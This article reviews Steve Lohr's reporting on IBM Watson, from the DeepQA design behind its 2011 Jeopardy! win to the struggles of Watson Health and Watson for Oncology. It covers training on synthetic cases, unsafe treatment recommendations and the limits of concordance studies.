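# Steve Lohr's reporting on IBM Watson, from the Jeopardy! win to the health-care setbacks

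## Who Steve Lohr is and what Watson was built to do

Steve Lohr, a technology and business reporter, covered IBM's Watson for The New York Times from its years of commercial promise to a 2021 retrospective, "What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?". Watson began as a computer that answered quiz questions, and in February 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. IBM later used the name as a brand for many AI products. The company set up a health-care business, Watson Health, in 2015 and sold most of that business's data assets in 2022. Lohr covered nearly all of this period, so his reporting at each stage can be compared with the evidence on what Watson could do. This account of his Times articles is based on published summaries, not their full text.

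Lohr graduated from Columbia's journalism school in 1975, according to the Brown Institute's *Steve Lohr named 2013-2014 Brown Fellow*. Edge's *Steve Lohr* lists a decade of foreign postings for the Times in Tokyo, Manila and London, and Simon & Schuster's *Steve Lohr* dates his move to technology to the early 1990s. He has written two books on the field: *Go To* (2001), a history of software and the people who programmed it, and *Data-ism* (2015), which examines data science and its use in making decisions. He worked on *Data-ism* during a fellowship at Columbia in 2013 and 2014, in the middle of IBM's commercial push for Watson.

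He also shared in the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting, which went to the staff of the Times for the iEconomy, a series on Apple and other technology companies, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *2013 Pulitzer Prizes* (2013). Some critics thought Apple was an easy target, a view reflected in the title of Fortune's *The New York Times gets its Pulitzer for picking on Apple* (2013). Lohr and Charles Duhigg wrote the series' article on patents, "The Patent, Used as a Sword". In Fresh Air's *In Digital War, Patents Are The Weapon Of Choice* (2012), Duhigg described one of the article's cases, in which a speech-recognition startup spent $3 million winning the first of six patent suits brought by a larger rival, Nuance, and then sold itself to Nuance. Communications of the ACM's *Weighing Watson's Impact* reports that by 2011 IBM was working with Nuance to turn Watson from a quiz machine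 into a medical product.

### A machine for one quiz show

A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and contestants have to reply with a question naming the thing it describes. Three contestants compete to press a buzzer first. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants have to judge whether they are confident enough to buzz.

IBM wanted a public challenge to follow Deep Blue, its computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. David Ferrucci, the computer scientist who led the Watson project, recalled in a first-person account that executives had pitched the idea around the company for several years and that most people thought it impossible. Ferrucci (2013) adds that nobody else was willing to take it on. In MD News' *An Exclusive Interview With Dave Ferrucci* (2011), he said the project had not started out as a plan to transform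 health care. The team had business uses in mind from early on, including health care, but for four years it tuned and measured Watson's performance on a quiz.

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-week attempt to adapt IBM's existing question-answering system to *Jeopardy!*. The adapted system got 13% of the clues right. The team analyzed nearly 2,000 old games and found that winning contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62% of the clues and got 92% of those right.

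The team responded with a software design called DeepQA, which generates many candidate answers to a question, gathers evidence for each, and ranks them. They assumed from the outset that no single algorithm would be good enough. Most of DeepQA's parts come from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

### How Watson answered a clue

One clue that Ferrucci and colleagues work through is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, but it would be easy to answer Gerald Ford, who granted the pardon.

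Watson first analyzed the question by parsing the sentence in several ways and looking for the "focus", the part of the clue that the answer can replace to make a complete statement. Here the focus is "He", which suggests only that the answer is a man. The grammar is more helpful because it shows that the clue describes a pardon without naming the person who received it.

Watson then ran many different searches over its stored texts and extracted several hundred possible answers from the results, Nixon among them. The team accepted many wrong candidates at this stage because later steps could not recover a right answer that was missing from the list. They tuned the searches until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Quick tests then selected roughly 100 candidates for closer study.

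Watson then searched again for each candidate answer, adding it to the words of the clue. These searches found passages such as "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs then scored the evidence, and the Nixon clue shows why Watson needed so many. A program that counts shared words, giving rare words more weight, rates Ford and Nixon about equally because both names occur in the passage. So does a program that looks for long matching stretches of text, such as the date. A third program compares the logical structure of the clue and the passage. It rates Nixon above Ford because the clue describes the person who was pardoned.

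Other clues depended on different programs. On a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favored Bolivia because a border dispute had often put it in the news. Geographical evidence and closer reading of the passages moved Argentina to the top.

Watson then merged candidates that were the same answer under different names, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe. A statistical model, which the team had trained on old clues with known answers, weighted each candidate's scores and combined them into a single estimate of the probability that the candidate was right. IBM called this estimate Watson's confidence.

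The last step was to decide whether to buzz, and here the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a clue is worth *D* dollars and Watson's confidence in its best answer is *c*. Buzzing gains *D* with probability *c* and loses *D* with probability 1 − *c*, so the expected gain is

*cD* − (1 − *c*)*D* = (2*c* − 1)*D*,

which is positive whenever *c* is above one half. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, report that the default threshold was indeed close to 50%. Their later simulations favored something a little lower early in the game, since silence gives rivals a free chance at the money. But Watson was slightly overconfident around the 50% mark, and its wrong answers often gave the right one away, so they thought the default may have been prudent.

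Near the end of a game, the threshold could change a lot. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 going into the last regular clue, worth $800, and its nearest opponent had $13,500. Players can at most double their money in the final round. A wrong answer would have left Watson with $27,200, more than twice the opponent's score, so the best threshold was zero, meaning Watson should buzz with any answer it had.

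### The match

The computer that did this filled ten racks, with 90 servers, 2,880 processor cores and 15 terabytes of memory. It had no internet connection during play. An early version on a single processor took two hours to answer one question, and spreading the work over the cores cut that to a few seconds. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* lists Wikipedia, encyclopedias, dictionaries, religious texts, novels and plays among the stored material. The team had also added related passages from the web beforehand.

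Watson's opponents were Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the show's history. They played in January 2011 at IBM's research center in Yorktown Heights, New York, and the games aired in February. Over two games Watson scored $77,147, Jennings $24,000 and Rutter $21,600. Few people had expected Watson to win by so much. When Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* polled 26 of the magazine's staff, half picked Watson, but they predicted margins of $5,000 to $25,000, and the actual margin was more than $53,000. IBM gave the $1 million prize to charity.

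Watson's best-known moment was a mistake in the final round of the first game. Under the category "US Cities", the clue asked for a city whose two largest airports are named after a World War II hero and a World War II battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson, which had to answer however low its confidence, responded "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks to signal its doubt. The mistake is less odd than it looks, because Watson treated whether a candidate was the right type of thing as only one piece of evidence among many, and often an unreliable one. Ferrucci (2010), in *Building Watson*, a set of slides with the same title as the team's paper, gives the example of a clue about the "liquid" that cushions a cell's nucleus. One type check scored "plasma" at 0.7 as a liquid and the right answer, "cytoplasm", at only 0.2. Rejecting every candidate of doubtful type would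 therefore have eliminated many correct answers.

Watson was very good, though its margin of victory overstates how good. In 55 practice games against strong former champions in late 2010, it won 39, or 71%. Ferrucci and colleagues had cautioned before the match that a handful of games could not give a statistically meaningful measure of how well the system answered questions. Some of Watson's advantage also had little to do with answering questions. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of Jennings's class all tried to buzz, Watson got in first about 70% of the time, compared with a third if all three were equally quick. Betting and choice of clues mattered as well. In simulation, the team's full set of game strategies raised Watson's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

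The language processing was still impressive for its time. Lillian Lee, a Cornell computer scientist who works on natural language processing, told Communications of the ACM that it was "an absolutely extraordinary achievement". Richard Doherty, an industry analyst, called Watson the most significant breakthrough of the century. Ferrucci was more cautious. He said the breakthrough was in how the team had combined existing techniques, and said of language understanding in general that "we have only scratched the surface".

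The quiz has since become an easy test. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested a freely available language model, a 9-gigabyte file running on one workstation, on 529,939 *Jeopardy!* clues from 41 seasons. It answered 67% correctly under strict scoring. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, got 95% right on a sample of 300 clues that aired in 2025 or later. Noever and McKee cite an analysis that puts Watson at about 75% of the clues in its match, counting those on which it did not buzz.

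### What the quiz left out

Most *Jeopardy!* clues are what researchers call factoid questions, which are short, concern one or a few particular things, and have an answer that somebody has already written down. The producers agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures, sound, or spoken instructions from the host. The remaining clues were still hard, full of puns and indirection, but each had one right answer, known in advance, and contained enough information to find it.

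DeepQA's confidence estimates depended on training with thousands of old clues that had an answer key. Much professional work lacks one, since two competent doctors can choose different treatments for the same patient, and it may take years to learn who was right, if anyone ever does. Watson could also leave clues to its opponents when its confidence was low. Around 2010, it was getting about 85% right on the 70% of clues where it was most confident. A system advising doctors could decline to answer too, but it would probably do so in the cases where they most wanted help.

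In 2008 the team tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, a standard research test with much plainer wording than *Jeopardy!*. Accuracy was about 35%, against more than 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. After they added components suited to the test and retrained the ranking model on its questions, accuracy passed 60%. This is encouraging about how well the design would carry over to new material, but less so about the finished machine, because even moving from one set of factual questions to another required new components and retraining. The retraining was possible because the test questions, like the *Jeopardy!* clues, came with answers.

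Watson's first step into medicine was another quiz, Doctor's Dilemma, an American College of Physicians competition. Ferrucci's slides describe running the unmodified *Jeopardy!* system on 188 of its diagnosis questions. One sample question asks for the skin rash associated with Lyme disease. Doctors rarely meet the problem in this quiz form. A patient with the rash may not remember a tick bite, may have a second illness, and may have a chart in which two earlier doctors disagree.

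Ferrucci's last slide contrasts specific questions with "rich, incomplete problem scenarios," using a patient's entire medical record as the example. Ferrucci, Levas and colleagues later described the steps needed to adapt the technology to health care in *Watson* (2013). Lohr reported in 2021 that Ferrucci had also warned colleagues at IBM about Watson's limits. In his own account of the project, Ferrucci described the medical system his team was then working on as a different kind of system from the one that won *Jeopardy!* It would offer several possible answers, sort the evidence by symptoms, drug interactions and patient history, and ask the doctor to confirm missing facts that would raise or lower its confidence. It would also show the documents behind each recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

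## IBM's commercial promises and Lohr's coverage, 2011 to 2016

IBM announced Watson's move into medicine the day after the last *Jeopardy!* game aired. Scientific American reported that IBM would combine Watson with Nuance's speech recognition and its software for interpreting clinical language, and that the product could be ready in as little as 18 months. Columbia University Medical Center and the University of Maryland School of Medicine would supply the medical expertise. In the scenario IBM described, a doctor unsure of a diagnosis would ask Watson aloud, and Watson would search textbooks, earlier cases and recent journals before giving an answer with a confidence score.

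IBM had not yet settled on what to build first. *Watson Looks for Work*, an April 2011 article by Moyer, mentions a system for small-town doctors facing a strange set of symptoms, a help-desk tool that would turn callers' complaints into language engineers could use, and possible machines for law and finance. The company hoped to have prototypes by the end of the year. Katharine Frase, IBM's vice president of research, said the hardest problem at that point was deciding which to do.

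### The WellPoint pilot

The first paying customer was WellPoint, a health insurer with 34.2 million members, which signed up in September 2011. Fitzgerald (2011) reported in *IBM putting Watson to work in health insurance* that the plan was for Watson to draw on a patient's chart, the insurer's history of treatments and medicines, and a library of medical texts. It would then list several possible diagnoses or treatments in order of confidence, with the basis for each. Lori Beer, a WellPoint executive, called it "a game-changer in health care". The partners planned a pilot for early 2012 at several cancer centers, academic hospitals and oncology practices.

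The agreement also covered helping WellPoint authorize treatments. Beer said patients need not worry that insurers would use Watson to deny benefits. By January 2014, according to Fierce Healthcare's *IBM's Watson slow to convert knowledge into dollars and cents*, WellPoint was using Watson to speed up these approvals, and one of its vice presidents said the system had become part of how the company did business. This task is much narrower than diagnosis, and it is closer to a quiz question than most of medicine is, because an insurer's written policy largely settles what it will pay for. Even so, Watson had trouble learning the policies at first.

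Lev-Ram (2012), in *IBM's Watson is changing careers*, reported that IBM planned to sell Watson as an online service, offer it on phones and teach it Japanese and French. Most companies were not ready for Watson, so IBM also started a program called "Ready for Watson" to set them up with simpler data analysis. IBM expected $16 billion in revenue in 2015 from its analytics business as a whole, including Watson and several large companies it had bought.

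### A billion dollars for the Watson Group

In October 2013 Virginia Rometty, IBM's chief executive, told colleagues that Watson should bring in $10 billion a year within ten years. According to IT Business Edge's *Is IBM Watson Struggling?*, the Wall Street Journal published this goal in January 2014 from a transcript that put Watson's total revenue up to that point at less than $100 million. Fierce Healthcare's account of the Journal report adds a target of more than $1 billion a year by 2018. It also describes the largest Watson contract, a project worth close to $15 million at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which one IBM executive had described as "in a ditch" early in 2013. MD Anderson's Lynda Chin said it was back on track.

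That same week IBM announced the Watson Group, a business unit with 2,000 staff and a $1 billion investment, including $100 million for startups building on Watson. Rometty said at the launch that Watson had the "potential to transform industry", as CRN's *IBM Creates $1 Billion Watson Group* reported.

Some people working closely with the technology were less impressed. MIT Technology Review's *Facing Doubters, IBM Expands Plans for Watson* (2014) quotes Steven D'Amato of the Maine Center for Cancer Medicine, an IBM collaborator, who said Watson was "still a medical student" and not ready for prime time. Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital helping IBM build a treatment adviser, had found that Watson picked out all the key data in a patient's records less than half the time. Peter Szolovits, who led an MIT group on clinical decision-making, complained that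 almost everything outsiders knew about Watson in health care came from IBM's marketing and publicity departments.

Rob High, the new unit's chief technology officer, replied that IBM had to use the system to improve it, because the developers needed real examples. This is a fair engineering point, and it would justify a long period of trials with a few hospitals, but it does little to justify the television advertising IBM was running at the same time.

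### Watson Health

On April 13, 2015, IBM created Watson Health, a unit in the Boston area that would sell Watson's analysis of medical data to doctors, hospitals, insurers and patients. John Kelly, the senior vice president who presented the plan, predicted that its online platform would become "the largest site of health care data in the world". He told Clancy (2015), in *IBM's new health care prescription*, that IBM had "a line at the door" of further partners.

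Of the first three partners, Apple would use the platform to support its software for health apps and medical research, Johnson & Johnson would build apps to coach people before and after operations, and Medtronic would create a service for people with diabetes. IBM also bought Explorys, a Cleveland Clinic spinoff that held data on 50 million patients, and Phytel, which made software that helped hospitals manage care and reduce readmissions. None of these plans required Watson to diagnose an illness, and IBM had mostly acquired data and customers.

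Lohr covered the launch the same day on Bits, the Times technology blog, under the headline "IBM Creates Watson Health to Analyze Medical Data". California Healthline's *IBM's Watson Health Unit Aims To Improve Quality of Personal Health Care* lists the post among its sources. AJMC's *With Major Industry Partnerships, IBM Hopes to Impact Personalized Healthcare* (2015), a digest of the Times report, names the partners and acquisitions and describes a planned online service offering "tailored insights". It opens with IBM taking Watson into health care "in a big way", a phrase Kelly also used with Clancy. The digest describes all this as IBM's plan, not as something Watson could already do. It includes no doubts about the plan, but it is only three paragraphs long and could easily have omitted any that the Times report raised.

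Doubts were easy to find by then. Two months later, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* noted that the predicted revolution in medicine had not yet happened. Mike Barborak, a Watson software engineer, told the magazine that asking Watson to read hundreds of pages of records and say what was wrong with the patient "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer", though IBM had invited doctors to imagine something very close to that in 2011.

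IEEE Spectrum blamed the apparent delay mostly on the public's unrealistic expectations, since improving health care is slow for anyone. That explanation seems incomplete, because IBM had done much to raise those expectations and other medical software was already in use. The magazine itself cited QPID, a record-analysis program from Massachusetts General Hospital that doctors had used in more than 3.5 million patient encounters the year before.

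### Why the revenue came slowly

IEEE Spectrum's description of how IBM trained Watson helps to explain the disappointing revenue. For each medical task, computer scientists and doctors had to assemble a reference database, enter case studies and ask thousands of questions. They then reviewed the answers, adjusted the algorithms by hand and tested the new version with fresh questions. Eric Brown, Watson's research director, said Watson was really a collection of technologies that IBM combined differently for each customer. Software companies usually make their money by writing a program once and selling it many times. IBM was doing a good part of the work again for each new use, as Ferrucci's team had when it tried DeepQA on questions from outside *Jeopardy!*

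IBM knew about the problem. David Kenny, who took over the Watson business in early 2016, said the company wanted it to become "more product-ized and repeatable". In October 2015, IBM had announced another $1 billion, this time for a consulting group to speed up sales of such systems. Fortune (2015) took this as a sign that IBM was still looking for ways to make money from Watson.

Outsiders had trouble measuring any progress because IBM did not publish Watson's financial results. At a meeting with analysts in February 2016, Rometty refused to report them separately and said, "I'm going to protect it and nurture it—we will disclose eventually". Kenny said Watson was already making money but gave no figures. Toni Sacconaghi, an analyst at Bernstein Research, estimated Watson's 2015 revenue at less than $200 million, according to *IBM Vows Transparency on Financial Reporting, With One Big Exception*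 (Darrow, 2016).

IBM's analytics business was bringing in about $18 billion a year, so it had apparently passed the $16 billion goal. Sacconaghi estimated that Watson accounted for at most about 1% of that. MIT Technology Review's *Don't Blame Watson for IBM's Slide* cites a January 2016 Financial Times article which argued that IBM had put so many technologies under the Watson brand that it was hard to tell what Watson was. The Technology Review piece also notes, in IBM's defense, that the company's revenue had fallen for 15 quarters in a row, largely because customers were renting computing power online instead of buying IBM's machines, and that even a very successful Watson would not have made up for that.

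### Lohr's two articles of 2016

In early 2016, five years after the match, Lohr wrote in an article on the AI business that IBM executives now "candidly admit that medicine proved far more difficult than they anticipated". *Watson perseveres in healthcare despite challenges* (Nelson, 2016) quotes this line and summarizes the rest of the article. Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist, told Lohr that expectations for AI were "way ahead of reality". Jeremy Howard, whose startup Enlitic was applying AI to medical scans, thought the technology could transform health care but called this "a 25-year project". Lohr also included the optimists' reply that people overestimate what technology can do in three years and underestimate what it can do in ten.

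The admission matters more than the outside criticism because it came from the company selling the product, but it did not slow IBM down. Lohr reported 7,000 employees in the Watson unit and 500 industry partners. By October, accounts of his next major article put the staff at 10,000.

Lohr's article, "IBM Is Counting on Its Bet on Watson, and Paying Big Money for It," appeared in October 2016. ETCentric's *IBM Looks to Commercialize Artificial Intelligence with Watson* summarizes it. IBM had invested billions of dollars in Watson and was advertising it on television with Bob Dylan and Serena Williams. Industry experts questioned how quickly IBM could build a business around Watson. Tom Austin of the research firm Gartner said IBM had pursued "big, bespoke moonshot initiatives" that were slow and extremely expensive. He added, "It seems like they're swimming upstream with that." IBM responded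 that Watson had always been a long-term commitment. The research firm IDC expected the AI market to grow from $8 billion in 2016 to $47 billion in 2020.

Much of the money had gone into data. InsideHook, drawing on the article, puts the total at $4 billion in *Why IBM Spent $4 Billion on Medical Data*. The news at the time was a service for cancer doctors that IBM was starting with Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company. According to Fierce Healthcare, Quest and the Broad Institute, a research center, would sequence a patient's tumor to find its mutations. Watson would then compare these with medical literature, clinical trials and a Memorial Sloan Kettering database, and list treatments that might suit them. Watson was helping doctors choose treatments for patients who already had a diagnosis, although ETCentric describes it as helping to diagnose cancer.

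The strongest evidence for Watson in the article came from the University of North Carolina's cancer center. Voicebot's digest, *NYT* (2016), reports that Watson recommended the same treatment as the center's specialists 99% of the time, and that in 30% of cases it found an option they had missed. Both figures can be true if Watson listed several options for a patient, including the one the doctors chose. But a system that produces long lists can score well on both measures without being much help in choosing among the options. Neither figure measures whether any patients did better.

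According to these accounts, the skeptics in Lohr's October article question the business, while the medical evidence it presents is all favorable. His article earlier that year came closer to the medical problem. Lohr was not naive about IBM in either article, but more than two years before, the Journal had reported on Watson's poor revenue and MIT Technology Review had reported on its trouble with patient records.

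### Lohr's views on data and high-stakes decisions

Lohr set out his own views on AI in his book *Data-ism*, which came out in March 2015, a month before the Watson Health launch. IBM is one of the companies the book follows, and getAbstract's summary describes it as a former giant that nearly failed and was recovering. According to the Publishers Weekly review (2015), the book opens in an intensive-care unit where 20 beds generate an estimated 160,000 data points a second, far more than any doctor can follow. The reviewer found Lohr enthusiastic about what software could do with such data but "not a mere cheerleader", since he also warned that algorithms can make harmful mistakes and that people cannot measure everything important.

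Lohr returned to the subject in a November 2015 talk, published as *Civility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Lohr, 2016). A data scientist at an advertising company had told him that if her algorithm was wrong, somebody saw the wrong ad. "It's not a false positive for breast cancer," she said. Lohr argued that decisions with serious effects on people's lives "can't be a black box" and had to leave room for human judgment. The talk mentions Watson once, alongside Google search and Apple's Siri, as an example of AI already in use.

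In December 2016, two months after his article on IBM's bet, Lohr gave an interview to the database website ODBMS.org, published as *Big Data and The Great A.I. Awakening. Interview with Steve Lohr* (Zicari, 2016). Asked whether data, algorithms or money mattered most in AI, Lohr cited Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, who had told him that better algorithms might put a company months ahead, but nobody could copy its data. On medical diagnosis, lending, hiring and crime prevention, Lohr said that "Better on average isn't good enough". An advertiser can be satisfied with more sales overall, but a diagnosis affects one person. He wanted systems that could explain their recommendations, and a "human in the loop" for most such decisions.

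Lohr did not mention Watson in the interview, and reading these views as a warning about it would be a stretch. His view about data even favors IBM's strategy. If data is the advantage that rivals cannot copy, then buying the records of 50 million patients looks sensible. IBM is missing from the six companies Lohr named as having big pools of data, but he did not say why. The strategy's weakness was that more data does not always help. When IBM tried to model the decisions of Memorial Sloan Kettering's lung cancer specialists, IEEE Spectrum reported, sometimes no articles or guidelines contained the right answers, and the developers had to learn them by watching the doctors.

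Lohr's second view is closer to a warning, since it covers diagnosis and requires more than good average results. IBM could still have agreed with it completely. From the WellPoint deal onward, the company had promised a system that would show the basis for its answers, and Ferrucci had wanted to leave the decision to the doctor. Lohr's two conditions are sensible for a system that already gives good advice, but it was still unclear whether Watson's advice was better, even on average, than what doctors would have done anyway.

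Lohr came closer to that problem in the November 2015 talk, though he was speaking about data in general. He asked whether people who rely on data are measuring what they really want to know, or only "what is most easily measured". The question also applies to the North Carolina figures, because it is much easier to count how often Watson agreed with a panel of doctors than to find out whether its advice helped their patients.

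## What happened when cancer hospitals used Watson

Three cancer centers each worked with IBM on a different product. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering trained Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments and was sold by IBM to hospitals around the world. MD Anderson paid for its own system for recommending treatments, the Oncology Expert Advisor, but never put it into clinical use. The University of North Carolina (UNC) helped develop Watson for Genomics, which matched the mutations in a patient's tumor to published research and possible drugs.

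### Memorial Sloan Kettering and the doctors' notes

Ari Caroline led a team of analysts at Memorial Sloan Kettering when the hospital began working with IBM in 2012. In Aventine's podcast episode *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, Caroline said he had hoped for a joint research project but ended up dealing with IBM's business side, which wanted data and doctors' time.

He wanted Watson to help with reading patients' records. The fixed fields in a record mostly serve billing, and doctors put much of what matters for treatment into free-text notes. In breast cancer, for example, the diagnosis code often reflects the extent of the disease. But a doctor choosing a treatment also needs to know whether the tumor is positive for the biomarker HER2, which is usually in the notes.

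Caroline said that Watson was frequently wrong when the hospital tried it on records, and that it made recommendations even when it lacked the information to do so. The task had seemed to suit a machine that won *Jeopardy!* by finding facts in text. On the show, Watson had usually not answered when its confidence was low, but it had learned to estimate its confidence from clues with known answers.

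According to Caroline, IBM's engineers corrected individual rules and settings but did not change the underlying system. He is not a neutral source, since his boss took him off the project around the start of 2014 and he still calls IBM's conduct a "bait and switch". But his account fits the hospital's finding, from about the same time, that Watson often missed key data in patients' records.

The finished product avoided some of this by having people enter the data. In September 2017, the medical news site STAT published an investigation of Watson for Oncology, which Scientific American reprinted as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, STAT's reporters met a nurse who spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details before clicking a button marked "Ask Watson". IBM said the product could by then extract and summarize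 a lot of text from records, though a clinician had to verify the result.

### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

Watson for Oncology showed doctors a list of treatments in three colors: green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for not recommended. STAT reported in 2017 that the rankings came entirely from training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. Watson's literature search only supplied journal articles as background reading, but because they came with the list, a doctor could easily assume that the rankings were based on them.

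STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer, where three oncologists sat across the table from five IBM engineers. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another possibility was more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but there was little evidence for that either. The doctors had to pick a color despite the limited evidence. "We don't have a randomized trial to support every decision," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist.

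Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomized trials. This is a reasonable case for Watson, since a doctor who rarely sees a particular cancer might well want to know what Memorial Sloan Kettering would do. But IBM did not always describe the product that way. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told STAT that the amount of data removed any bias, though IBM later said she was talking about Watson in general. At Jupiter, a doctor was telling patients they were getting "a worldwide consultation".

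STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) added details from slides that Andrew Norden, Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented inside IBM a year earlier. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the system on "synthetic" cases, which describe invented patients. IBM used 635 cases for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer, and had chosen these numbers without advice from statisticians.

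Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that real cases go out of date as treatments improve, and that invented ones can cover a wider range of options. The hospital was right that cases can go out of date. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead Watson trainer, said that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week, after a presentation at one conference. But John Kelly, the IBM executive who had launched Watson Health, told an audience in 2018 that Watson "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". Watson had learned which treatments a few doctors preferred, and its training did not include how long patients lived after each one.

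The articles that came with a recommendation did not always help. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, but cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread there. Kang could not find out why Watson had recommended the drug. If the articles played no part in the recommendation, listing them did not provide the kind of explanation Lohr had wanted from AI systems.

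### Unsafe recommendations and known harm

Norden's slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal hemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding.

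Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this case came from system testing, not a real patient. The slides mention no harm to patients, and Casey Ross, one of the STAT reporters, told Aventine that they never found an example. Doctors made the final decisions, which probably explains much of the lack of known harm. For the same reason, we can't infer much from it about the quality of Watson's advice.

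The slides also included complaints from customers. A doctor at Jupiter told IBM, using an expletive, that the product was worthless and that the hospital had bought it partly for marketing. IBM told Fortune (Morris, 2018) that STAT's report was not "an accurate or timely representation". It told STAT that it had released 11 updates in the previous year and added national treatment guidelines for several cancers.

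Some users did like Watson. Uhn Lee, who ran the Watson program at Gil Medical Center in South Korea, said that showing survival rates on a screen helped junior doctors challenge their seniors. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

### What concordance studies measured

Most of the published evidence for Watson for Oncology came from concordance studies, which measure how often a system's recommendations match doctors' choices. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* is a fairly typical example. Three breast cancer specialists chose treatments for 88 past cases without seeing Watson's advice. Not every specialist reviewed every case, so there were 223 reviews.

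| Watson's rating of the treatment | Specialists' choices (223 reviews) | Treatment patients had actually received (88 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 78.5% | 69.3% |
| For consideration | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| Not recommended | 12.1% | 19.3% |

The first two rows add up to an 87.9% rate of agreement between Watson and the specialists. In these cases Watson's advice would have changed little, because the specialists had already picked a treatment it rated acceptable. Any improvement would have to come mainly from the other 27 cases, about 12% of the total, and the study does not show whether Watson or the specialists were right in each.

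One of the three specialists had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering. 84% of the time, she chose a treatment that Watson recommended, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could easily be chance (*P* = .1), but it is also what we would expect if the study partly measured how closely a doctor's habits matched those of Watson's trainers.

Agreement rates also depend on what researchers count. A study at Manipal, a cancer center in India, compared Watson with the hospital's tumor board, a panel of specialists who review cases together. The two agreed in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases, again counting treatments that Watson listed only for consideration, according to The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*. In a Chinese study of breast cancer chemotherapy, summarized in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*,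 total agreement was 69%, but Watson recommended only 25% of the doctors' choices outright.

In an unpublished Danish study, Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy the system. The low rate does not prove that Watson's advice was bad, because a treatment that is right in one country can be unusual in another. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that included the oncology department, thought Watson gave too much weight to American research. South Korean researchers found that their national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer.

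Concordance is most useful as evidence for places like the Mongolian hospital. If Watson reliably agrees with good specialists, a hospital without specialists can get something close to a specialist's opinion. But IBM would still have needed to test whether patients there did better, since the local doctors had to treat them with the drugs and equipment available.

Norden made a similar criticism inside IBM. In his slides, he said the concordance studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warned that a rigorous study could be embarrassing or seriously damage the business. In public, he defended selling Watson without a clinical trial by pointing out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because it is obvious what happens to people who jump without a parachute, whereas an oncologist would have treated most of Watson's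 patients anyway.

IBM said in 2017 that it was pursuing studies of Watson's effect on doctors and patients, but had not completed any. Researchers kept measuring agreement between Watson and doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) also looked at prognosis in gastric cancer. That study was retrospective, which makes it hard to learn much about Watson's benefits, because patients with straightforward cancers may be more likely both to get the treatment Watson recommends and to recover.

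By August 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had halted or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Healthcare IT News' *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*. Kelly replied that 230 hospitals and health organizations were using IBM's three cancer tools and that the tools had reached 84,000 patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology by July 2021, when Lohr's retrospective appeared, according to Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?*.

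### MD Anderson's Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012. The Oncology Expert Advisor would analyze the records of patients with lung cancer or leukemia so that doctors could give treatment advice and match patients with clinical trials. Lynda Chin, who led the project, hoped it would eventually raise the standard of cancer care worldwide.

Chin told STAT in 2017 that teaching a machine to read a medical record was "a lot harder than anyone thought". Her team spent many hours dealing with acronyms, shorthand and human errors. They also had to work out how to test such a system safely. But she called the lack of data a showstopper. Chin wanted Watson to find groups of patients who responded differently to the same treatment, and even 10,000 lung cancer patients are not many once divided this way. IBM had no network of hospitals that could supply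 more.

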